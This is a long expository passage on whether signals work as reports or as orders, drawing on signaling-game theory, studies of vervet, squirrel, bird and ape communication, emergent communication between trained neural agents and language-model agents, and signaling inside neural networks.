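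In a signaling game, a signal that fully met the first criterion would determine the state, and one that fully met the second would determine the act. A signal that met both would be neutral, like m1 in the basic game. Functional reference therefore can't separate reports from orders. Price and colleagues note that the original vervet studies left it unclear whether an eagle alarm referred to a kind of raptor, an escape strategy or both.

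The best-known criticism of functional reference concerns the origins of language. Wheeler and Fischer (2012), in *Functionally referential signals*, argue that monkeys can partly control when they call but can't choose which call to give, so their calls aren't conventional symbols. They also argue that receivers have to do more to interpret a vague call than a highly specific one, because they need the context. They conclude that the concept is no longer useful.

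*Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) describes an experiment in which Fischer's team flew a drone over West African green monkeys, close relatives of vervets. The monkeys gave calls that sounded like the vervets' eagle alarm, although the team had never heard them give alarm calls to birds of prey. The link between a threat from above and this type of call therefore seems to be largely innate.

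An innate signal can still have content. If the danger from eagles has kept the call in use, then on a payoff-based account the call could mean "eagle" and be false when a monkey gives it in response to a drone. Testing this would require evidence about how the call affected survival, which playback experiments don't provide.

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino argued in 2013 that a signal can be functionally referential even if it depends on context. In later work, which Stegmann discusses, he holds that a signal carries information about anything whose probability it changes, given some background data. This allows for calls that receivers interpret in context. But Stegmann objects that an eagle alarm also makes it more likely that the caller has stopped feeding and that other monkeys will take cover, and biologists don't count either as part of the call's meaning. Because taking cover is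 an act by the receivers, Scarantino's account, like Skyrms's vectors, gives the call information about both states and acts.

Stegmann proposes instead that a signal's content is whatever accompanied past signals when the receiver acquired its response, through learning or evolution. On this view, as on Skyrms and Barrett's, a predator's copy of a firefly's mating flash is false. Stegmann's view gives a more specific answer, but it allows only content about conditions, so it can't classify any signal as a pure order.

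### The same call in different contexts

Male vervets in South Africa bark at leopards and other ground predators, but also during fights between groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played a male's bark to eight adult females. Each female heard the same recording twice, once while her group was fighting its neighbors at least 30 meters away and once during a calm period. During fights, the females spent less time looking toward the loudspeaker and less time watching their surroundings. Half of them startled during calm periods, but none did during fights. None ran for a tree or bush either time.

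These results count against reading the bark as a fixed order such as "climb a tree". They also fit earlier findings by Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett (2014). In *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops to terrestrial and aerial predator alarm calls*, monkeys most often responded by looking at the source of the sound, and those that took evasive action were as likely to choose an action unsuited to the predator as a suitable one. Even looking depended on the context in Deshpande and colleagues' experiment, which counts against reading the bark as a fixed order to "look here".

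The bark isn't a precise report either, since males use it for both predators and fights. Females seem to combine it with what they already know. Deshpande once saw this go wrong during a fight, when several monkeys at the front gave alarm calls at a jackal stalking a monkey farther back. The monkeys that weren't fighting hardly reacted, and the jackal's target escaped up a tree only at the last moment. Each side could have been following its usual rule, as on the river nights in the lantern game.

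Populations can also respond differently to the same call. Fichtel (2020), in *Monkey Alarm Calling*, compares wild Coquerel's sifakas, a kind of lemur, with a semi-captive population that faces birds of prey but no ground predators. When they heard the species' general alarm call, the wild sifakas looked down and climbed up, while the semi-captive ones looked up and climbed down. Fichtel reports no difference in how the two populations used the call. The call therefore can't be a single fixed order for the whole species, but it could still be an order with a different meaning in each population.

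Leopards may also be receivers of vervet alarm calls. Isbell and Bidner (2016), in *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) alarm calls to leopards (Panthera pardus)*, tracked both species in Kenya with GPS collars. Leopards within 200 meters quickly changed direction and moved away after vervets gave alarm calls, but kept moving forward if the vervets stayed silent. The call could mean "leopard" or "climb" to another vervet, and "we have seen you" or "go away" to the leopard. The GPS tracks show a correlation, but leopards might leave because they notice the monkeys watching them, not because of the call. Playing recorded calls to leopards would be a better test.

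### Squirrels and urgency

California ground squirrels usually whistle at hawks and chatter at predators on the ground, but Donald Owings and David Hennessy reported in 1984 that they sometimes swap the calls. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* explains that the squirrels chatter at a hawk that is still far away and whistle at a ground predator that is already close. The calls therefore seem to depend on how soon other squirrels must react.

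A call that identified the predator could inform many decisions, whereas urgency is more closely tied to one, because "there is no time" and "run now" apply in nearly the same situations. *The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world* (Donaldson, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2007) uses a signaling game to explain why such calls might evolve. When there are fewer signals than states, the model tends to produce codes that group states calling for similar responses.

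We can illustrate this with four equally likely situations and two signals. (The payoffs are invented.)

| Situation | Run | Stay and watch |
|---|---|---|
| hawk close | 4 | 0 |
| coyote close | 4 | 0 |
| hawk far away | 1 | 3 |
| coyote far away | 1 | 3 |

If one call means "close" and the other "far away", the squirrels' average payoff is 3.5. If the calls mean "hawk" and "coyote" instead, receivers do best to run on hearing either, and the average is only 2.5. Donaldson and colleagues prove that the second kind of code isn't evolutionarily stable, because both signals lead to the same act. Vervets need different escapes for different predators, so a code that groups situations by the best response will also group them by predator. The same process could therefore produce both calls that look like names and calls that look like commands.

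The code that evolves need not be the best one. Donaldson and colleagues also analyze the payoffs we used for land, river and sea attacks. A second code, which uses one signal for both river and sea, is also stable, though its average payoff is 6, compared with 7 for the best code.

By Zollman's criterion, a call that signals "close" is an order if we count four situations as states, but neutral if we count only "close" and "far away". The swapped calls are good evidence that squirrels don't sort danger simply by type of predator, but we can't tell from them how many states to count.

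Squirrels may offer a better test of Lewis's criterion than vervets. Columbia Gorge News reports that in playback experiments Owings and Daniel Leger published in 1978, squirrels that heard a chatter ran away, then sat up and looked around. Those that heard a whistle also ran but didn't sit upright until about two minutes later. This fits the idea that a whistle calls for action while a chatter leaves the receiver more choice, though looking around could also be part of a fixed response.

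Ground squirrel alarm calls may not all work this way. Hare, Fetterly and Downs (2015) claim in *Richardson's ground squirrel (Urocitellus richardsonii) alarm calls communicate response urgency, and are referential* that this species' calls convey both urgency and the kind of predator.

### Is begging a report of need or a demand?

A hungry chick's begging could mean "I am hungry" or "feed me". Unlike the players in Lewis's game, a parent and chick can want different things, because a chick may benefit from extra food that the parent would do better to keep or give to another chick.

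The standard model is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991. It is named after an English poet and soldier who, when wounded in battle, is said to have given his water to another man whose need he thought was greater. A donor, here the parent, has some food to keep or give away. The beneficiary, here the chick, may or may not be in great need and can send a signal that lowers its own chance of survival. Because the two are related, each player's payoff is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for a parent and chick.

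Suppose that giving up the food lowers the parent's chance of survival by d = 0.2. Going without it lowers a needy chick's chance by a = 0.8 and a well-fed chick's by b = 0.3. Before we subtract any cost of begging, the payoffs are:

| Chick | Parent's act | Chick survives | Parent survives | Chick's payoff | Parent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needy | feeds it | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| needy | keeps the food | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
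| well fed | feeds it | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| well fed | keeps the food | 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.35 |

The parent wants to feed only a needy chick, but the chick always wants to be fed. If begging cost nothing, a well-fed chick would beg too. Begging is honest if its cost, c, is high enough to deter a well-fed chick but low enough for a needy one to pay:

b − rd < c < a − rd

In this example, c must be between 0.2 and 0.7. If c is 0.25, only needy chicks beg, and the parent feeds only chicks that beg.

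The begging call then matches one state and one act, so tests that use only probabilities give it both indicative and imperative content or neither. The conflict of interest between chick and parent gives us a reason to distinguish the two. "Feed me" describes what a chick wants whether or not it is needy, but the parent benefits from responding only if the call is a sign of need, which is what "I am needy" describes.

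Functional content does not support reading the begging call as "I am needy". Suppose one chick in ten is needy. Without signals, the parent would never feed, and its average payoff would be 1.325. Honest begging raises this to about 1.333, and raises the chick's average from 1.15 to 1.195. But when a needy chick begs, the parent's payoff is only 1.175, which is below its baseline, so the begging call has no functional content, the same problem we saw with leopard warnings. Silence does have functional content, because both players beat their baselines when a well-fed chick stays quiet.

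If half the chicks are needy, honest begging leaves both parent and chick worse off than if the parent ignored signals and always fed the chick. Honest begging can still be an equilibrium, because the parent would not feed a silent chick.

Experiments have tested both links in this game, from need to begging and from begging to feeding. Chicks of many species beg more when researchers keep them hungry. Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested the second link in a 1998 study of reed warblers, small birds that often raise cuckoo chicks by mistake. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick in a reed warbler's nest, and the parents brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo of similar size. When the researchers also played a cuckoo's begging calls beside the nest, the parents brought as much as they would for a cuckoo.

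A cuckoo chick calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers. The call could be a false report that the nest holds several hungry chicks, or a demand for food that the host parents obey. Playback experiments show that the call affects feeding, but they can't establish which description is right.

Differences between species give some support to the view that begging is a report. In 2016, Shana Caro and colleagues compared more than 100 bird species and found that parents in poor or unpredictable environments were less responsive to begging and more likely to feed larger chicks. Parents seem to use begging as one source of information among several. But the pattern would be the same if begging were a demand that parents could refuse, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

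### Drumming, gestures and combined calls

Apes make some of the clearest apparent requests. In 1991, Christophe Boesch reported that Brutus, the alpha male of a chimpanzee group in Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, communicated by drumming on trees. When he drummed on two trees in succession, the group turned to travel in the direction from the first to the second. When he drummed twice on one tree, the group rested for about an hour. When he drummed twice on one tree and then once on another, the group rested briefly, then set off in the new direction.

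Huttegger finds it hard not to read the chimpanzee Brutus's drumming as an order. But chimpanzees that wanted to stay with Brutus would respond the same way if it meant "I am going that way." The drumming matches both his plan and the group's movement, so comparing probabilities doesn't help us choose between these readings unless we refuse to count his plan as a state. Boesch's observations also concern a single animal. Playing back the drumming while Brutus stayed still could show whether it controlled the group's movements, but not whether the others took it as an order or as information about his plans.

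In 2014, Catherine Hobaiter and Richard Byrne studied the gestures of wild chimpanzees in Uganda using a method that builds in an imperative reading. They inferred each gesture's meaning from its "apparently satisfactory outcome", the response that made the signaler stop gesturing. If a chimpanzee kept gesturing until another moved away, for example, they took the gesture to mean "move away". They identified 19 meanings from 66 kinds of gesture, and most of these meanings read naturally as requests.

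This method can show that a gesture reliably leads to a particular act that the signaler seems to want, but not that chimpanzees only make requests, because it defines meaning by what the recipient does. If a chimpanzee gestured just to share a fact, there might be no visible response that made it stop. A gesture that meant "I want to be groomed" would end when grooming began, just as "groom me" would.

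Newer work on bonobos relies more on context. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analyzed about 700 recordings of wild bonobos and noted more than 300 features of the situations in which the bonobos called. They used a technique from linguistics that treats expressions as similar in meaning if they occur in similar contexts. By comparing combinations of calls with the individual calls in them, they found four combinations whose meanings seemed to derive from their parts. In three of these, one call seemed to modify the meaning of the other.

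This is evidence that meanings combine, but it doesn't show which of them are orders. The contextual features include what the bonobos did around the time of the call, so the measure of meaning mixes information about states with information about acts. To apply the informational criteria, researchers would have to separate the conditions before a call from the responses after it. Even then, a call that preceded travel might mean that the caller plans to leave or that others should come along. Another 2025 study, by Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues, has the same problem because it used the contexts of chimpanzee calls to compare their meanings alone and in pairs.

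The point at which an animal stops signaling may be more revealing if an experiment can separate what the receiver knows from what it does. Wheeler and Fischer describe a study by Catherine Crockford and colleagues in which wild chimpanzees that had found a snake were more likely to give alarm calls if others nearby probably didn't know about it. These calls look like reports, since they are most useful to chimpanzees that don't know about the snake. A stronger test would include a receiver that sees the snake but doesn't move away. The call resembles a report if the caller stops once the receiver has seen the snake, and an order if the caller continues until the receiver moves.

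## Messages between trained agents

Researchers can control what software agents know more easily than what a wild chimpanzee knows. They choose what each agent sees and which outcomes earn a reward, and they can swap one message for another at any point. In the field of emergent communication, they train neural networks together on a task and give them a channel for sending symbols. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that these symbols start with no meanings or rules for their use.

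The agents usually learn by reinforcement. After each attempt, training adjusts the networks to make choices that led to a high reward more likely. This resembles adding balls to the urns, except that adjusting a network for one input also changes its responses to similar inputs.

### Picking out a target

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) adapts Lewis's game to photographs. In each round, two networks get two images of different objects, such as a cat and a car, drawn from 463 kinds. A program picks one image at random as the target and identifies it only to the sender. The sender chooses a symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver, which gets the images in random order, then tries to pick the target. Both networks earn 1 if the receiver is right and 0 otherwise. After 50,000 rounds of training, every pair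 of networks succeeded at least 99% of the time.

The program chooses the target, and its choice, like the sender's wish in the two-box game, determines which image will earn the reward. A symbol for cats could therefore mean "the target is the cat" or "pick the cat", even though researchers call this a referential game, which suggests that the symbols are reports. As with "red", how the informational criteria classify the symbol depends on whether we describe the receiver's act as picking the first image or as picking the cat.

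One type of sender used only two symbols, yet its partner still succeeded 99% of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues interpret these symbols as roughly dividing living from nonliving things, but the choice of symbol must have depended on both images, not just the target. Otherwise, the receiver would have had to guess whenever both images called for the same symbol. With two symbols, this would happen for at least half of all pairs, limiting the success rate to at most about 75%. A symbol could depend on both images if it meant something like "the more animal-like one". Such a symbol carries little information about what the target is, but it determines which image the receiver picks. By Zollman's criterion, it is therefore an order if the states are the 463 kinds of object and the act is the choice between the two images.

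The design is still standard. *CtD* (2026) describes the basic setup, in which a receiver uses the sender's message to identify a target, such as a red triangle among other shapes.

### Goals for another agent to carry out

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Mordatch and Abbeel gave agents private goals that another agent might have to achieve. The agents move around a flat simulated space with colored landmarks. Each goal specifies an action (going somewhere, looking somewhere or doing nothing), a location and the agent who should act. A red agent's goal might be for a blue agent to go to the green landmark, and the blue agent can learn this only from the red one. The agents share a reward, and at each step each agent can send one of 20 symbols for a small penalty.

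The trained agents used separate symbols for actions, landmark colors and other agents. Mordatch and Abbeel give these symbols labels like "GOTO" and "BLUE-AGENT", which they say they chose only to make the messages easier to interpret. These labels make the messages look like orders, but the same symbols could have been labeled "my goal is for the blue agent to be at the red landmark". Communication raised the average reward in tests from −0.920 to −0.392, and the choice of labels does not affect this result.

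Some of the agents' behavior seems to favor the imperative reading. An agent that had to carry out its own goal could stay silent about it, and an agent that received the symbol for going set off toward the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to visit. However, symbols carry a penalty, so we would also expect silence from a sender that made only useful reports. Mordatch and Abbeel also rewarded agents for predicting other agents' goals, so training encouraged messages that made the sender's goal clear as well as messages that got other agents to act on it.

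When two agents asked a third to go to different landmarks, it acted on the average of the two goals. This is weak evidence for the indicative reading. Averaging would disobey two orders but might be a sensible compromise between two wishes. However, the receiving network pools all its incoming messages into one set of numbers, so the averaging may simply result from that design.

Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, studied a simpler task in which the sender sees a goal on a 5-by-5 grid and the receiver has to reach it. They describe some of the learned messages as places, such as "upper left room", and others as directions, such as "left" or "up". The empty grid has 24 possible goals, but using more than about 8 messages didn't improve performance, because the receiver always starts at the center and 8 shortest routes from there are enough to pass through every goal.

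A message that selects one of 8 routes carries at most 3 of the 4.6 bits needed to identify the goal, but it specifies the whole route. If we count routes as acts, the message is an order by Zollman's criterion. This may depend on the receiver always starting in the center. If the receiver started in a different square each time and the sender couldn't see which one, a route from the center would be much less useful, and the sender would probably have to identify the goal's location.

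### Positive signaling and positive listening

If agents earn more reward with a channel than without one, they must be using it somehow. To measure how, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides communication into two parts. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if receiving some message instead of a blank changes what it does.

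Speaker consistency (SC) measures one form of positive signaling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next act a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The sum runs over all acts and messages, and the probabilities are frequencies over many rounds. Instantaneous coordination (IC) uses the same formula, except that a is the *other* agent's act. SC doesn't apply to Lewis's sender, whose only act is signaling, but we can measure the sender's positive signaling by the mutual information between signals and states.

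IC can fail to detect that a receiver relies on the message. Lowe and colleagues imagine a game in which the payoffs change every round and one agent always truthfully signals its next act. The other agent chooses the best reply, which is sometimes a1 and sometimes a2, depending on the payoffs. Over many rounds, the message alone doesn't help an onlooker predict the reply, so IC is 0.

IC can also be high when neither agent is listening. If both agents see the payoffs, one agent's message may correlate with the other's act only because both depend on the payoffs. IC is therefore sufficient evidence of positive listening only if we can rule out such a common cause, although Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient.

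Their own measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), avoids both problems by changing the message while holding everything else fixed:

CIC = average over rounds of Σ p(m) Σ π(a | o, m) log [π(a | o, m) / p(a | o)]

The first sum runs over messages and the second over acts. π(a | o, m) is the probability that a receiver with observation o performs act a after message m, and p(a | o) is the average of that probability over the messages. The whole quantity is close to Calcott and colleagues' measure of average control.

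Lowe and colleagues' published algorithm sets each weight p(m) to the probability that the sender would send m in that round. Implemented as written, this gives every signaling system a score of 0, because a sender that sees s1 never sends m2. Weighting all messages equally avoids the problem, and the numbers that Lowe and colleagues report suggest that they did this.

### Messages that no receiver used

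Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of agents that could exchange messages before simultaneously choosing acts. Both agents saw the payoffs, which changed randomly every round. The agents chose from 2, 4 or 8 acts and 4, 6 or 10 messages. Their interests overlapped only partly, so each could benefit from predicting what the other would do.

With normal training, an agent's messages carried information about its next act. The agents seemed to be announcing their plans. But SC was about as high when Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the receiver:

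| Training | SC with 2 acts | SC with 4 acts | SC with 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| receiver gets random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| separate networks for messages and acts | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The correlation between an agent's messages and its acts came from the design of the networks. Each agent computed both from the same internal layers, which training had organized according to the act the agent would choose. Even an untrained message output would therefore correlate somewhat with the act. With separate networks for messages and acts, speaker consistency (SC) nearly disappeared.

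The CIC results confirm that receivers mostly ignored the messages. By the formula, a message that makes no difference should score 0, but the minimum scores Lowe and colleagues report are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of messages, so their calculation seems to have added a constant. If we subtract those minimums, the average influence is 0.022 with two acts, 0.005 with four and 0.000 with eight. Both agents could see the payoffs, so the messages did little to help a receiver predict the other agent's act.

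If receivers ignore these messages, the messages have no functional content. They therefore don't report an agent's intentions, even though they help an onlooker predict its acts, as the entries in the lookout's logbook do.

### Training agents to signal and listen

Agents can also get stuck in a babbling equilibrium and never start to use the channel. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by adding two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce. The signaling loss is

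L(signaling) = −E[λ H(average message policy) − (H(m | x) − H target)²]

Here x is everything the sender has experienced so far, E is an average over such experiences, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards the sender for using all its symbols about equally often overall. The second rewards it for keeping the entropy of its choice after any particular experience near a chosen target, so that the choice is fairly predictable. Together they push the messages to depend on the sender's experience. Eccles and colleagues report that maximizing mutual information directly worked poorly.

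The listening loss compares the receiver's choices with and without messages:

L(listening) = −Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

Here x is the receiver's history, x′ is the same history with the messages removed, and π̄ is an estimate of how the receiver would act without them. Reducing this loss makes the receiver's acts depend more on the messages.

Eccles and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the speaker and listener each see a different handwritten digit, and both earn 1 if the listener gives the sum. In the other, called Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure in a set of tunnels but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but has trouble finding it. The table shows how many of 50 runs in each condition did clearly better than agents could without communicating:

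| Added loss | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 28% |
| listening | 88% | 64% |
| signaling | 98% | 84% |
| both | 100% | 94% |

The losses don't specify what the messages should mean. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of satisfying the losses wouldn't earn a high reward. For example, a sender could signal something irrelevant, and a receiver could respond to each symbol with a different useless act. The losses only get both agents to start using the channel, and the shared reward then has to favor a useful code.

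Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, an idea from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). This reward produced no successful runs in the digit task, though we might expect it to produce orders. A speaker can strongly influence a listener with messages unrelated to its own digit, so the reward doesn't encourage it to send anything useful.

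### Why listening isn't obeying

These measures can show whether agents are communicating, but not whether they are reporting or ordering. Positive signaling connects a message with what the sender observes, as a report does, and positive listening connects it with what the receiver does, as an order does. But a signaling system in the basic game scores the maximum on both measures, and its messages are still neutral between indicative and imperative.

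Zollman's example of the two captains shows that the measures also fail to separate signals that aren't neutral. The scores below are in bits. "Receivers pooled" means we pick a captain at random and ignore which one we picked. CIC gives equal weight to both signals.

| Code | Signal about state, receiver known | Signal about state, receivers pooled | CIC, receiver known | IC, receivers pooled | Zollman's verdict |
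|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| signaling system with one receiver | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| same signal to both captains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | report |
| different signals to the captains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | order |

Positive signaling and positive listening are maximal under every code. As with average control, the difference appears only when we pool the receivers. IC misses some cases of listening because it doesn't account for the receiver's circumstances, but this makes it useful for finding reports. When CIC is high and IC is low, the receiver uses the message but responds to it differently in different circumstances.

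The digit task provides a larger example. Suppose all ten digits are equally likely, the speaker uses one symbol for each, and the listener always answers correctly. The symbol carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits about the speaker's digit. It carries only about 0.71 bits about the listener's answer, because a speaker's 3 can lead to any answer from 3 to 12. Yet once we know the listener's own digit, the symbol completely determines the answer, so CIC is 3.32 bits. By Martínez and Barlassina's principle, this is a report, although the listener's answer depends on it every time. (We could still call the act "add 3", which the symbol does determine, so the problem of grain remains.)

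Treasure Hunt is closer to the basic game. In a typical successful run, one symbol went with treasure in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When Eccles and colleagues replaced all later messages with that symbol, the other agent reached the tunnel in about 36 steps on average instead of 101. Like a playback experiment with vervets, this shows that the message controls behavior. But reaching the rightmost tunnel generally means going right, so the result fits both "it's in the right-hand tunnel" and "go right". A symbol for one of the middle tunnels would better separate these readings, because receivers on opposite sides of the tunnel would have to move in opposite directions.

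Lowe and colleagues note that an agent might send a message to share an observation or to get another agent to act, and that telling the two apart will require new measures.

### Experiments that could show mood

One way to fill the gap is to train a sender and two receivers on Zollman's game and see whether they learn a code of reports or of orders. The receivers should share one network, with an extra input showing which job each has. Otherwise we could turn reports into orders by relabeling the symbols on one receiver's channel, as we did with the lanterns and bells.

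Both codes could earn the full reward, so the result would depend on which is easier for the networks to learn. With orders, the receivers' network can ignore its assigned job and follow the symbol. With reports, the sender can ignore which receiver it is addressing. It isn't obvious which simplification would make learning easier.

Training a sender with one receiver and then introducing a second receiver with a different job would be easier but less informative. If the second receiver couldn't learn to use the messages, the messages probably omitted details of the state that the first receiver didn't need. If it could, the messages might be either neutral or reports, because both identify the state.

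Training with a single receiver may also limit the information in a message. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), successful agents' messages tended to carry little more information than the receiver still needed for its task. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) finds a looser relationship, a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and accuracy. If messages do tend toward the minimum, adding receivers with different needs during training would change the messages being tested.

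A second kind of experiment would change who sees the goal. In Kajić and colleagues' game, researchers could vary the receiver's starting square, or show the goal to the receiver and the walls to the sender. They could also let the receiver sometimes see the goal and then send it a conflicting message. When agents share a reward, a receiver should learn to follow whichever source is more accurate, just as Revere does in a town without fines, so following the message would not be enough to show obedience. To test for obedience, researchers would need to add a separate penalty for ignoring messages.

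*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) introduces games in which every act has some value, so the speaker has no single correct act to signal and has to give partial information instead.

No published study seems to have tested whether messages that agents learned from scratch are indicative or imperative. Sumers and colleagues' mushroom game comes closest, since its guide chooses between instructions and descriptions, but the meanings of both are fixed in advance. According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), researchers in this field have mostly studied whether agents develop signals that refer to things outside themselves, and have paid little attention to whether the signals refer to the speaker.

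Researchers sometimes design messages to have an indicative or an imperative reading. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one group of agents has an extra training objective that makes their messages carry information about what they observe. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) instead defines a target for communication as the part of the sender's knowledge that, together with the receiver's own view, is sufficient to determine the receiver's best next act. In its experiments, this target consists of the item to work on next and the type of action to take. A message containing only those two things would look a lot like an order, but a receiver with a different job would need a different message.

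### Language models as senders and receivers

Agents built on language models are trained on languages that already distinguish reports from orders, so they don't have to invent a way to mark mood. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two older agent languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, which were designed to mark each message with a type such as "inform" or "request". The study uses categories of speech act, including assertions and directives, to classify the messages that language-model agents write to each other in the game *Among Us*.

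*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) counts imperative verbs in messages between agents that share a simulated world, comparing agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with agents running on Gemma 4. About 74% of messages from one model and 52% from the other contained a sentence beginning with a verb such as "move", "craft" or "wait", sometimes after the name of the agent addressed. The count measures grammatical form, so it would miss a request phrased as "I need wood", and it doesn't show whether the receiver had anything left to decide.

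Other experiments replace natural language with made-up tokens, as in *From Signals to Structure* (2026), where two language-model agents play a referential game. But the sender is prompted to develop "signal-to-object conventions" and the receiver to track which messages go with which objects. The agents therefore start by treating signals as names for objects, so their success can't show that this interpretation emerged from the game.

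In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language-model agents exchange numbers while playing matrix games. The study measures the mutual information between the most common symbol in a message and the receiver's act, then compares it with the result of shuffling messages between runs. It concludes that receivers are sensitive to the messages. This tests for positive listening, but it relies on correlation, so it could also pick up cases where earlier rounds influenced both the message and the act.

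Language models would allow a more direct experiment. Researchers could intercept a message like "Mine the iron by the river", replace it with "There is iron by the river", and leave everything else unchanged. The two sentences share much of their content but differ in mood, much like the pairs that Chen wanted signaling games to explain. If receivers that had several useful tasks to choose from mined the iron more often after the first sentence, the order would have an effect that the report lacked. Researchers would also need to test "You should mine the iron by the river", which is declarative but recommends the same act, to check that the difference came from the grammar and not just from mentioning mining.

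## Whether parts of one network are senders and receivers

In the experiments with trained agents, researchers chose which network would send, which would receive and what would pass between them. Nobody makes these choices inside a single network. Each layer affects the next, but so does each domino in a falling row, and we don't normally call a falling domino a signal. So we need to know whether an internal state is a signal before asking whether it is a report or an order.

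A sender-receiver analysis needs two parts that each follow a rule, something that passes between them, and a process that shapes both rules according to their results. *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith 2013) describes a division of labor in which the sender acts as the receiver's eyes and the receiver as the sender's hands. The shaping process distinguishes signals from what biologists call cues. A sender's behavior changes, through evolution or learning, depending on how receivers respond. Dark clouds are a cue because they help us predict rain but form the same way whether or not we carry umbrellas.

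### Signals between cells

An animal's senses and muscles roughly fit the sender-receiver pattern. But Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that the sender and receiver are not simply everything upstream and downstream of a sign. In the clearest cases, the sign is something passive and easy to produce, like a lantern, that one party controls and the other interprets. Hormones are fairly similar. Neurons, however, combine the activity they pass along with other activity and create new patterns, so it is hard to say where the sender ends and the sign begins.

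Artiga quotes Godfrey-Smith as saying that a neuron's firing might be a signal, the reception of a signal or the sending of another one, depending on how we divide up the network. Artiga replies that neuroscientists already gather evidence about such divisions. For example, the occipital face area and the fusiform face area both help people recognize faces. One hypothesis is that the occipital area does the early processing and passes its results to the fusiform area. Another is that the fusiform area makes a rough classification before the occipital area analyzes the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which counts against the first hypothesis. Such evidence can show which area sends and which receives, but it is less clear what would show how much of the brain to count as the receiver.

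The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that neurons are the right units to treat as senders and receivers. In her view, a receiver must be able to gain something from its environment by acting on signals, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. According to *Evolving Enactivism*, in 2012 she considered several candidate signals, including electrical impulses and neurotransmitters, and several candidate receivers, from single cells to groups of neurons. She concluded that brain areas may exchange meaningful information of a minimal kind, but that only whole organisms clearly combine flexibility with the competence to act. In *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), Cao also considers synapses, the junctions between neurons, which fit the idea of impulses as signals more cleanly than whole neurons do, and non-neuronal cells called astrocytes, which may also signal.

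A message can also have a reader but no sender. Cells read DNA, but Godfrey-Smith argues that no sender wrote it, because mutation and selection produced sequences worth reading. He also thinks the content of DNA is closer to an instruction about what to make than to a description of the world. Similarly, no part of a trained network wrote its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network's activations, the temporary values it computes for each input, are better candidates for signals.

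### One payoff for every part

Training usually gives all parts of a network the same payoff, because a single loss measures the whole network's performance. The parts therefore have no conflict of interest like the one between a parent and a begging chick.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, also makes the parts adapt to each other. We can see how in a network with just two weights. The input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The sender multiplies x by w to produce a message, and the receiver multiplies the message by v. The result should equal x, so if we use half the squared error as the loss, it is

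L = ½(wv − 1)²

Each training step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss:

change in w = η(1 − wv)v

change in v = η(1 − wv)w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. If v is 0, the receiver ignores the message and w doesn't change. As long as wv is below 1, a negative v changes w in the opposite direction from a positive v. How the sender's rule changes therefore depends on the receiver's rule, and vice versa.

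Small steps from w = 0.5 and v = 0.2 lead to about w = 1.05 and v = 0.95. From w = 0.2 and v = −0.5, they lead to about w = −0.95 and v = −1.05, so the sender flips the input's sign and the receiver flips it back. These two results are again the straight and crossed codes. If both weights start at 0, neither ever changes, much like players stuck in a babbling equilibrium.

Other conditions hold less well. Training may not reach a Nash equilibrium, because gradient descent finds only small improvements and researchers often stop before it has found them all. The weights stay fixed after training, so no process is still maintaining the signals. This isn't a problem for Millikan's or Shea's theory, since past success can determine content in both. But Shea and colleagues' functional content requires an equilibrium that selection is maintaining, so we would have to substitute the network's state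 at the end of training.

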